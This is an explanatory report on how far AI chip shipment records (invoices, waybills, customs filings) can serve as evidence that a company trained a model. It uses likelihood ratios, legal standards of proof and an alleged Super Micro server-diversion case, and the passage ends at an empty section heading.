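# AI chip shipment records as evidence of model training

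## What shipment records contain and what "training use" means

AI chip shipment records are commercial and official documents that log the sale, transport, customs entry or receipt of processors used for artificial intelligence models. They include invoices, bills of lading, customs filings and signed delivery receipts. AI chips are also called accelerators. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is an older chip that is still a common standard of comparison. Most accelerators are shipped inside a server, which typically holds eight of them, or inside a rack of servers.

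Governments, courts and researchers often treat shipment records as evidence that somebody used the chips to train a model, although the records don't state this. A well-known case dates from early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested DeepSeek evaded American export controls to build R1, and that US officials were investigating whether it had obtained Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. That suspicion combines two claims, that restricted chips reached DeepSeek and that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. Shipment records bear directly on the first claim, but they bear on the second only when combined with a good deal of other evidence.

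### One order, from chip maker to data center

Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia wants 1,000 H100s. It probably buys them inside servers rather than directly from Nvidia. Companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build these servers and, according to Gao and Hawkins, sell them to data centers either directly or through intermediaries. The operator might order 125 eight-chip servers from a distributor, which orders them from a server maker, which buys the chips from Nvidia. A carrier then flies the servers out, brokers file customs declarations at both ends, and someone signs for the delivery.

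The same chips have been sold three times, each time with a separate invoice and a different buyer. Nvidia's own invoice goes to the server maker. Nvidia's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) separates direct customers (distributors, server manufacturers, system integrators) from indirect ones (cloud providers, internet companies, public bodies). Nvidia partly infers who ends up with its chips, because it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and it warns that the true figures may differ.

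The usual paperwork looks roughly like this, though practice varies by country and company.

| Document | Who writes it | What it usually records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Seller | Buyer, billing and delivery addresses, model, quantity, price | Buyer's accounts staff; auditors, by sample |
| End-use statement | Buyer or end user | Declared end user, site and purpose | Seller's compliance staff; the licensing agency, if the sale needs a license |
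| Packing list | Shipper | Crates, contents, weights, often serial numbers | Whoever unpacks the crates |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | Carrier or freight forwarder | Shipper, consignee (the party due to receive the goods), route, packages, weight | Carrier, for packages and weight but rarely for contents |
| Export and import declarations | Exporter, importer or their brokers | Parties, tariff code, quantity, value, destination or origin | Customs officers, who open a small share of consignments |
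| Delivery receipt | Carrier; the recipient signs | Date, place, packages received | Usually nobody beyond the two signatories |
| Asset register | Data center operator | Serial number, rack position, installation date | Operator; outside auditors or inspectors, if they have access |

Most of the facts in this file come from the seller or the buyer, and the other parties copy them. The carrier takes the description of the goods from the shipper, and the customs broker takes it from the invoice. Four documents that agree may therefore all repeat a single statement, and they will all be wrong if that statement was false.

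The unit counted also changes along the way, from chips to servers to crates. Customs codes are broad. Heading 8471 of the international tariff covers data-processing machines in general, so a server with eight H100s and a server with none can enter a country under the same heading. Singapore's authorities faced this difficulty in 2025 when they investigated a consignment of Dell and Super Micro servers, which Law Minister K Shanmugam told reporters "may contain Nvidia chips", without confirming it. Serial numbers solve the problem because they let investigators match a particular machine on a packing list to one in a rack, whereas without them investigators can only compare totals.

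Some newer records contain more detail. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule exempts chips destined for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided that BIS receives certain monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, the export-control classification, the product name and stock number, the computing power, the quantity and the date. This is far more informative than a customs code, particularly about ownership, but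 none of the required items covers what the chips will be used for. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules come a little closer. Its trade minister said data centers there will have to disclose power use as well as chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and power use is at least some evidence of whether machines are running.

### Billed to, shipped to, installed at

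An order has at least three locations. The billed-to location is where the invoice goes, the shipped-to location is where the carrier delivers, and the installed-at location is where someone racks the server and connects it to power. For a small purchase, all three may be the same building, but for large orders of AI hardware they are often in different countries.

Nvidia often bills a sale in one place and ships the chips to another, as its Singapore figures show. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it billed $23.7 billion of sales to customers in Singapore, 18% of its revenue. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or at most about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of what Nvidia billed there went somewhere else. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralize their invoicing. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the three months to July 2025, when Singapore's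 share of billing had reached 22%, US-based customers placed the orders behind more than 99% of the revenue billed there for data center chips in the export-controlled classes. Treating the billing figures as chip locations would greatly overstate how many chips went to Singapore, and might also cast suspicion on the wrong people.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) drops the billing table, sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead, and restates earlier years the same way. Both breakdowns of fiscal 2025 revenue cover the same $130.5 billion of sales, which include gaming cards and networking gear as well as AI chips.

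| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | no separate line |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

When revenue is grouped by customer headquarters, Singapore no longer appears and China's total grows by $7.9 billion, so Chinese-headquartered customers must have had at least that much billed outside China. This grouping is better for identifying buyers but no better for tracing where the hardware went. Nvidia cautions that both the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. For example, it estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwanese-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers in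 the United States and Europe.

Neither table covers installation. A carrier's duty ends at the delivery address, which may be a warehouse or a freight forwarder's depot. In the 2025 server case, Singapore's authorities knew the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but Shanmugam could not say whether Malaysia was their final destination.

### Training, inference, experiments and idle time

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets or changes them. The chips run a batch of data through the model, measure how far the outputs fall short of a target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeat the cycle many thousands of times. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in May, warns exporters when training may trigger a license requirement.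 A footnote defines training as "feeding large quantities of data into the model" while optimization algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance.

The footnote's definition describes the training cycle but sets no minimum amount of computation. It also leaves unclear whether fine-tuning, a lighter adjustment of an existing model, qualifies when it uses only a few thousand examples. Such fine-tuning is training in the broader sense of any computation that changes a model's parameters.

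Inference means running an existing model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, while its parameters stay fixed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, of which training is the most computation-heavy part, and deployment, in which many copies of the model can run at once. A popular model can therefore fill a data center where no training takes place. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model generates attempts at a task, which looks like inference on the hardware, and the developer then uses the scored attempts to update the parameters.

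Experiments and idle chips are two other categories that are easy to forget. Developers run many short experiments to test a design or a mixture of data, and throw away most of the resulting models. These experiments are training, but not of any model the public has heard of. Chips sit idle when they are in crates, in racks that don't have power yet, waiting for repair, or switched on with no job to run.

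The same chips can serve several purposes. Nvidia attributes its fiscal 2025 growth to demand for its Hopper chips, which include the H100, for use in language models, recommendation engines and generative AI. Recommendation engines choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, and BIS exempts commercial ones from its 2026 remote-access controls because it does not regard them as the same national security threat. The law can therefore treat two purchases with identical invoices differently, depending on what the buyer does with the chips after delivery.

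### Units of computing power

Four units recur in this field.

- **FLOP.** One arithmetic operation of the kind models use (a "floating point operation"). Analysts state the size of a training run as its total FLOP.
- **GPU-hour.** One accelerator for one hour. The figure may mean hours available or hours in use, and the two can differ widely.
- **H100-equivalent.** A mixed stock of chips expressed as the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's older A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100 on peak 16-bit speed. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how well chips train large models.
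- **Total processing performance (TPP).** The measure in US export rules: a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

The Malaysian order of 1,000 H100s comes to 15.8 million TPP. The 2026 BIS rule applies to data centers that give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. The order's chips provide 720,000 GPU-hours over 30 days. If one job used every chip for all 30 days and ran at an assumed 40% of peak speed, it would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP.

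A shipment record that gives the chip model and quantity is enough to calculate total processing performance (TPP) and H100-equivalents. Calculating available GPU-hours also requires the dates of operation. The FLOP used to train an AI model depend on how long the training job ran, how many of the chips it used, and their utilization, none of which shipment records contain.

### Who relies on the inference

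Export enforcement agencies are the most active users of shipment records. BIS says its 2026 controls are meant to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced models on American chips. But its threshold is based on access to computing power and doesn't require proof that anyone trained a model. This is sensible given the evidence likely to be available, since officials can count chips far more easily than training runs.

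Designers of international agreements face a similar problem. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would need some account of how many chips each party held, and Sastry and colleagues list an international chip registry among the possible tools. They also propose using public information about quantities of computing power to estimate what AI capabilities different actors have or will have. Independent researchers make estimates of this kind.

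Prosecutors can use invoices and waybills to show that restricted hardware reached a prohibited buyer. Civil suits can also depend on how chips were used. Shareholders sued Nvidia in 2018, alleging misleading statements about channel inventory and about the effect of cryptocurrency mining on demand for its graphics processors. That dispute was partly about what customers did with their chips, which a count of chips sold would not show.

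These users can tolerate very different amounts of error. An estimate of a country's total computing power is still useful if a few thousand chips are misplaced, but an error of that size could invalidate an accusation that a named company trained a named model on a particular consignment.

### Six steps from delivery to a trained model

Between "these chips were delivered" and "this company trained this model on them" lie six separate claims.

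1. **The record is true.** The sale or delivery took place, and the goods, quantity and parties were the ones on paper.
2. **The chips arrived and stayed.** They reached the stated site, and nobody moved or resold them before the alleged training.
3. **They were installed and ran.** The site had the power, cooling and networking to operate them, and someone switched them on.
4. **They ran training.** The work changed a model's parameters, as opposed to serving users or running some unrelated program.
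5. **The run was the one alleged.** It produced the model in question, and not an experiment, an earlier version or a different model.
6. **It was done for the party alleged.** The owner of the chips and the developer of the model may be different companies.

Remote access has made the last claim harder to take for granted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access usually means a customer rents time on chips in somebody else's data center and never takes possession of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that in the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. BIS's 2025 statement accounts for this by distinguishing the data center provider that holds the chips from the party "for or on behalf of"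 whom the training takes place.

If any step in the inference is weak, the inference fails, but the conclusion may still be true. The company may have trained the model on other chips, or other evidence may show that it used these. Proof that the record is accurate, that the chips stayed where they were delivered and that they ran establishes a capacity to train. Showing that training took place also requires evidence of what the chips computed and who ordered the computation.

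## How much a delivery record changes the probability of training

A record that 10,000 accelerators reached a company makes it more likely that the company trained a large model. How much more likely depends on how common such training is among similar companies and how often companies that don't train large models receive just as many chips. Shipping documents contain neither figure. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied this kind of problem because courts often have to decide what a purchase proves about a later act.

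### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

US federal courts apply a very low test for admitting evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The advisory committee's note to the rule gives the example of a person who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. The purchase doesn't show who fired, but a court would normally want to hear about it. The committee also quoted an old saying among evidence scholars, "A brick is not a wall." The commentary on Hawaii's version of the rule, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, adds that judges should ask whether the evidence is sufficient only when all the individually insufficient pieces are in place.

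A chip delivery record is clearly relevant to whether training took place, but its relevance tells us almost nothing about how far it goes toward proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes three meanings of the "weight" of evidence: the probative value of a single item, whether the whole body of evidence meets the standard of proof, and completeness, or how much of the expected evidence has been found. A file of flawless waybills is still badly incomplete as evidence of training if it contains no job logs or electricity bills.

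### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of probative value is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

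The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the evidence, and ideally come from a base rate. The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence is taken into account.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in five companies of a certain kind trained a large model last year, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose that investigators would find a record of 10,000 delivered accelerators for 90% of the companies that trained one and 30% of those that did not. The second figure is above zero because companies also buy chips on that scale to serve users or run recommendation engines. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4. Finding the record therefore raises the probability of training from 20% to about 43%.

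It may be easier to see with 100 such companies.

| | Trained a large model | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 10,000 accelerators | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Verified absence of such a delivery | 2 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A delivery record more than doubles the probability of training, but most of the companies that have one (24 of 42) did not train a large model. Reading the 90% figure as the probability that a company with the chips has trained is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant's blood matches a stain, and 5% of unrelated people would match by chance. If the prior probability that he was the source was 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, whereas the fallacy would give 95%.

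The ratio depends as much on the 30% figure as on the 90%. A large cloud provider is almost as likely to receive 10,000 accelerators whether or not it trains models itself, so the ratio is close to 1 and the delivery record is almost no evidence of training. For a company with few users and no cloud business, the ratio could be far above 3.

How much a delivery record raises the probability of training also depends on the rival claim. The record is strong evidence against the claim that the company had no chips, but it can't distinguish training on the chips from using them to serve users, because the delivery would be the same in either case. According to the encyclopedia, a defendant can always invent a rival story that fits the evidence equally well, and courts should be wary of stories made up for the purpose. That warning doesn't apply to serving users, which is an ordinary reason to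 buy accelerators.

### A case where quantity did prove use

Deliveries alone sometimes nearly prove what the buyer did with the goods. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler that had supplied morphine to Dr. Tate, who practiced in a South Carolina community of about 2,000 people. According to the testimony, an average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate received 79,000 half-grain tablets in a little over two years, and by late 1939 his monthly shipments would have allowed him to give 400 average doses a day. No lawful practice of that size could have used so much, so the probability of those deliveries under the innocent explanation was close to zero and the likelihood ratio was very large.

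The Court contrasted morphine with sugar and cans, which moonshiners buy but which have many legitimate uses, and it warned against "piling inference upon inference". The wholesaler's conduct also mattered, because it had offered bulk discounts and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it. A small quantity is much weaker evidence. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that possessing a small amount of cocaine did not by itself establish that the holder was distributing it.

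Export-controlled accelerators are like morphine in that the law restricts who may have them, but like sugar in that they have many uses. A smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips is far too big for a hobbyist but a sensible size for serving a popular model. The Direct Sales argument would work for chips only where the quantity is far beyond anything the buyer could need for work other than training.

### Why verified absence counts for more

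If inspectors establish that no such delivery took place, the probability of training drops from 20% to about 3%. In the example, 10% of the companies that trained would show this result, perhaps because they rented their chips, compared with 70% of those that did not train. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/7, which lowers the odds of training from 1:4 to 1:28. This is a larger change than a delivery would produce, since a delivery triples the odds.

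The absence of a large chip delivery can be stronger evidence against large-scale training than a delivery is for it, because a large stock of chips is almost necessary for such training but far from sufficient. This depends on how many companies that train nothing also hold chips. If only 5% of them had received 10,000 accelerators, compared with 90% of the companies that did train, a delivery would multiply the odds of training by 18 and its absence would divide them by 9.5, so the delivery would be the stronger evidence. With AI services in wide use, however, large deliveries to companies that do little or no training are probably common enough that the absence of a delivery is the stronger evidence.

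A file that is merely missing the record does not count as "verified" here. If the inspectors' search would find only 80% of the deliveries that really happened, finding nothing lowers the probability of training to about 8%, or to about 14% if the search would find only half.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, estimates that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. The study concludes that nobody can be fully confident that there are no hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

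Looking for data centers instead of chips is even harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, many of which could house one part of a training run split between several sites. As chips become more energy-efficient, small groups of them become harder to detect by their power use. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from production through resale. A finding that chips are absent is useful only if the count of chips is good.

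### The six steps multiplied

The 43% in the example is the probability that a company trained some large model by any route. An accusation that it trained a particular model on a particular consignment is true only if all six claims between delivery and a trained model are true. The figures below are also illustrative, and each assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Running product | Chance that the chain breaks here |
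|---|---|---|---|
| The record is true | 0.95 | 95% | 5% |
| The chips arrived and stayed | 0.90 | 86% | 10% |
| They were installed and ran | 0.90 | 77% | 9% |
| They ran training | 0.60 | 46% | 31% |
| The run was the one alleged | 0.50 | 23% | 23% |
| It was done for the party alleged | 0.80 | 18% | 5% |

No single claim looks unlikely, and most look quite safe, but the whole accusation is only about 18% likely to be true.

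The probabilities have to be conditional because the claims depend on each other. For example, chips cannot run at a site they never reached. Suppose an analyst asked six experts separate questions, such as "how likely is it that these chips ran at this site?", without telling them to assume the earlier claims were true. A careful expert would answer that question with 77%, which already includes the doubts about the record and the delivery. Multiplying six such answers would count the early doubts repeatedly and give about 1% instead of 18%.

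The same mistake worked against the defendants in two well-known criminal cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the 1960s trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins in Los Angeles, where a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as "man with a beard" and "man with a mustache" as though they were independent, and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple, and the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict. In Britain, a pediatrician squared 1 in 8,543 to get a 1 in 73 million chance of two natural infant deaths in Sally Clark's family, ignoring any genetic or environmental cause the brothers might have shared. An appeal court later overturned her conviction.

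In the chip example, the total depends most on the fifth claim, that the run was the one alleged. Certainty about that claim would double the total from 18% to 37%, whereas certainty that the chips ran training would raise it to 31%. Shipment records bear mainly on the first two claims, and even proving the first three would raise the total only to 24%. Once the delivery is reasonably well established, an investigator with limited time should therefore spend it on finding out what the chips computed and for whom. The 0.6 for training in particular would need replacing in any actual case, because the share of computing that goes to training differs from one operator to another.

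### How much proof a decision needs

Whether a probability of 18% or 43% is enough depends on the decision it is used for. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute over money, the parties share that risk about equally, so the balance of probabilities (called preponderance of the evidence in American courts) is enough. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all of the risk and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, where more than money is at stake, as in deportation and some fraud cases.

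Judges mostly avoid putting numbers on these standards, but scholars often do. The last column below shows the likelihood ratio that all the evidence together would need to meet each standard, starting from the example's prior odds of 1 to 4.

| Standard | Common numerical reading | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | No agreed figure; below 50% | Below 4 |
| Balance of probabilities | Above 50% | Above 4 |
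| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75–80% | 12 to 16 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 90–95% | 36 to 76 |

The delivery record's ratio of 3 falls short of every standard except possibly the lowest, reasonable suspicion, which American police need for a brief investigative stop. A record of ownership can supply reasonable suspicion. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a truck's license plate, learned that the registered owner's driver's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the stop was reasonable because the deputy had no information suggesting that someone else was driving. A chip register might similarly justify an inquiry, but it would not justify a finding that the registered owner had trained a model.

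The numerical thresholds depend on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is relative to the other. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The same reasoning supports acting on much weaker evidence when a false alarm does little harm. If missing a secret training run is nine times as bad as inspecting a site for nothing, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a secret run is above 10%, and the 18% accusation is well above that threshold.

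A high probability may still not be enough for a verdict. In one hypothetical, a bus injures a woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was. Most lawyers think she should lose, even though 80% is well above the civil threshold. One explanation is that the ownership figure would be the same no matter whose bus hit her. A delivery receipt has the same weakness, because it would be identical whether or not the chips were later used for training. Some scholars reply that distrust of statistics is a bias, given how often eyewitnesses are wrong, and in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the court used market shares to assign liability among drug companies. Still, a case that rests on deliveries and a general statistic about how companies use their chips is likely to meet resistance.

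### Courts do not multiply probabilities

Critics of probability in court have a good argument against the chain calculation. If a plaintiff must prove two independent claims and proves each to 70%, she has apparently met her burden on both under the common law and should win. But her case as a whole is more likely false than true, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this conjunction problem in 1977, and it gets worse as claims are added. With six claims, even 89% on each gives slightly less than 50% overall. If the fifth step in the chip example were 0.55 instead of 0.50, a court that took the steps one at a time could find all six proved, although the accusation would be 20% likely to be true.

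The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies. Philip Dawid proposed using likelihood ratios to measure how strongly the evidence supports each claim, instead of measuring how probable each claim is given the evidence. Rafal Urbaniak showed that the problem can recur with likelihood ratios, because the ratio for the combined claim can be lower than the ratio for either part. Edward Cheng suggested comparing the plaintiff's story with each specific alternative separately, instead of with all the alternatives combined. Others would have courts judge the whole story against all the evidence at once.

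Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two leading critics of the probability approach, hold that courts compare explanations and pick the more plausible one. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, answers that this differs less from the probability approach than it appears to, because comparisons that are consistent with each other amount to posterior odds, even if no one in court calculates them.

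The chip accusation would also fail when compared with competing stories. In the last column of the chain table, it has an 18% chance of being true, lower than the 31% chance that the chips ran something other than training and the 23% chance that they trained a different model. The conjunction problem is a real difficulty for a theory of what courts do, but it is no reason for an analyst or a treaty inspector to believe a six-part story more than the probabilities of its parts justify.

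### Where the prior comes from

The 1-to-4 prior is the least certain number in the example, and people who disagree about it will still disagree after reading the delivery record. The same record would raise a 5% prior probability of training to only 14%, and a 50% prior to 75%.

Part of the difficulty is choosing a comparison group, which statisticians call the reference class. The base rate of training could be the rate among all buyers of 10,000 accelerators, among data center operators in Malaysia, or among companies that have already published a model, and these rates may be very different. The same problem arose in the court case of Charles Shonubi, who was arrested at a New York airport for smuggling heroin. To estimate how much he had carried on earlier trips, the prosecution used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector,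 but nobody proposed basing the estimate on toll collectors. James Franklin suggests using the group that shares every feature of the case known to affect the outcome, if data on that group exist.

Assigning a higher prior to companies from a particular country also creates a fairness problem. Investigators then need less evidence to accuse those companies than to accuse others, so the innocent ones are more likely to be falsely accused.

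When the prior is uncertain, analysts normally try a range of priors and see whether the conclusion holds. This works well for strong evidence. In a Minnesota paternity case, only 1 man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes by chance, so any prior above about 0.8% gives a probability of paternity above 90%. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the delivery record alone can bring the probability of training to 90% only if the prior was already 75%.

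### Several records from one source

An invoice, a waybill, a customs declaration and a delivery receipt usually all repeat the seller's description of the goods, in which case together they provide about as much evidence as one of them. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the four records then raise the probability of training from 20% to only about 43%. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be 81, and the probability would rise to 95%.

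The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras aimed at the same spot. If the first films someone who merely looks like the defendant, the second will probably film the same person, so it adds little evidence. Lazic lists avoiding double-counting of evidence among the minimal requirements of coherent reasoning, and notes that an assessor can weigh dependent items as a group. Applying this to shipping documents means asking who first recorded each fact. A carrier that weighed the crates itself adds evidence about their weight, and a customs officer who opened one adds evidence about its contents.

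Even four independent documents would not raise the probability of training to 95%, because each is evidence of training only insofar as it shows that the delivery happened. If 90% of companies that trained received such a delivery and 30% of the others did too, even certainty about the delivery gives a likelihood ratio of only 3. Better delivery records can therefore raise the probability to at most 43%, and going higher takes a different kind of evidence, such as power readings or job logs.

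## Whether the chips are where the record puts them

The chain calculation gave a 95% chance that the delivery record was true and a 90% chance that the chips arrived and stayed. Those figures may be much too high for advanced accelerators, though they would be reasonable for most office equipment. US export rules have blocked most sales of these accelerators to China since 2022, and Chinese buyers will pay well for smuggled chips. To supply those buyers, a seller has to show the manufacturer a lawful customer somewhere else, and prosecutors in several recent cases allege that people did this with false papers.

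### The servers sold to a Thai company

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York charged the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Steven Chang; and an outside broker, Willy Sun. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that huge numbers of them went on to China without a license. They say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

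The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company that helped launch Thailand's national AI cloud, and named the Chinese company Alibaba as one of the final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON or Super Micro, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

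Much of the paperwork in this case was probably accurate. Super Micro did sell the servers, and prosecutors agree that they traveled through Taiwan to the buyer in Southeast Asia. Thai import data fit this account. Bloomberg found that OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 for an audit, and rose steeply in April and May 2025. The timing also gives some support to the claim that OBON is Company-1. An analyst with the invoices, waybills and customs entries would have correctly concluded that a very large number of servers reached Thailand.

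The alleged lie was in the papers naming Company-1 as the end user. The inbound shipping records would not have exposed it, because they were complete before the onward journey to China began.

### A count of 2,107 servers

Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, describes how Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data center space.

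A stricter audit followed in August 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Sun told Liaw the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Prosecutors say that the auditors inspected non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. One of Super Micro's compliance employees was allegedly away from the site during the audit, at entertainment the buyer had paid for. A few days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the buyer, and in December it sent its own officer to inspect. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker put serial-number labels on some of the same replicas for that visit.

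However exact a figure like 2,107 is, it is strong evidence only if a staged warehouse would have been unlikely to produce the same result. In an invented example, an inspector thinks it equally likely that the servers are there and that they are gone. If genuine stock passes a count of labeled boxes 98% of the time and staged stock passes 80% of the time, a successful count raises the probability that the servers are there from 50% to only 55%. If the inspector instead switches on machines chosen at random, staged stock might pass 2% of the time, and success would raise the probability to 98%.

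Even a count of 2,107 genuine servers would have been poor evidence of training. Servers stored in warehouses are not running, so the count would have shown only that the buyer had them.

Some of the best evidence in the case comes from surveillance footage and encrypted messages, neither of which was made to persuade an auditor. The footage shows people preparing the replicas in December. In the messages, the defendants discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them, details that people coordinating real deliveries need to get right.

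Only part of this account is proved. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and he is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company.

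Sun admitted in his plea that he conspired with others to divert servers. The plea doesn't establish Liaw's guilt and doesn't by itself prove every figure in the indictment.

### Power and floor space

Asking where the buyer could power the servers was a simpler check than counting boxes. One server with Nvidia's Hopper chips costs around $264,000, judging by a customs record discussed below. At that price, the $2.5 billion in orders would buy roughly 9,500 servers. Each draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so together they need about 95 megawatts, before cooling. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more and draw more power, so including them would not change the total much.

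At four servers to a rack, 9,500 servers fill almost 2,400 racks. They also need roughly 6,000 square meters of floor space, if each rack takes up 2.5 square meters including its share of the aisles.

US officials made a similar comparison. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says they believe Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data center capacity its purchases required. By comparison, Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit* says all Thai data centers operating in 2024 had a combined capacity of about 350 megawatts. Bangkok data centers that rent space to outside customers and are not tied to one telecom carrier had about 105 megawatts in total. In May 2024, OBON announced a plan for a small data center in Bangkok.

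Nvidia rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson told reporters that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag, and that startups use servers as assets to help them raise money and secure data center space. Companies do order hardware before their buildings are ready, so a shortage of power doesn't prove smuggling. But early ordering is a hard way to explain a shortage this large, lasting through more than a year of rising orders, because accelerators lose value quickly while they sit in crates.

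If a buyer has more servers than its sites can power, the excess servers are not training models there, whether they are in storage or in another country.

The buyer might have rented space, so the check has to include leased capacity. This would explain why someone would forge a lease. An investigator should therefore get the capacity figure from the landlord or the electricity company rather than rely on the buyer's copy of the lease.

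### The servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan

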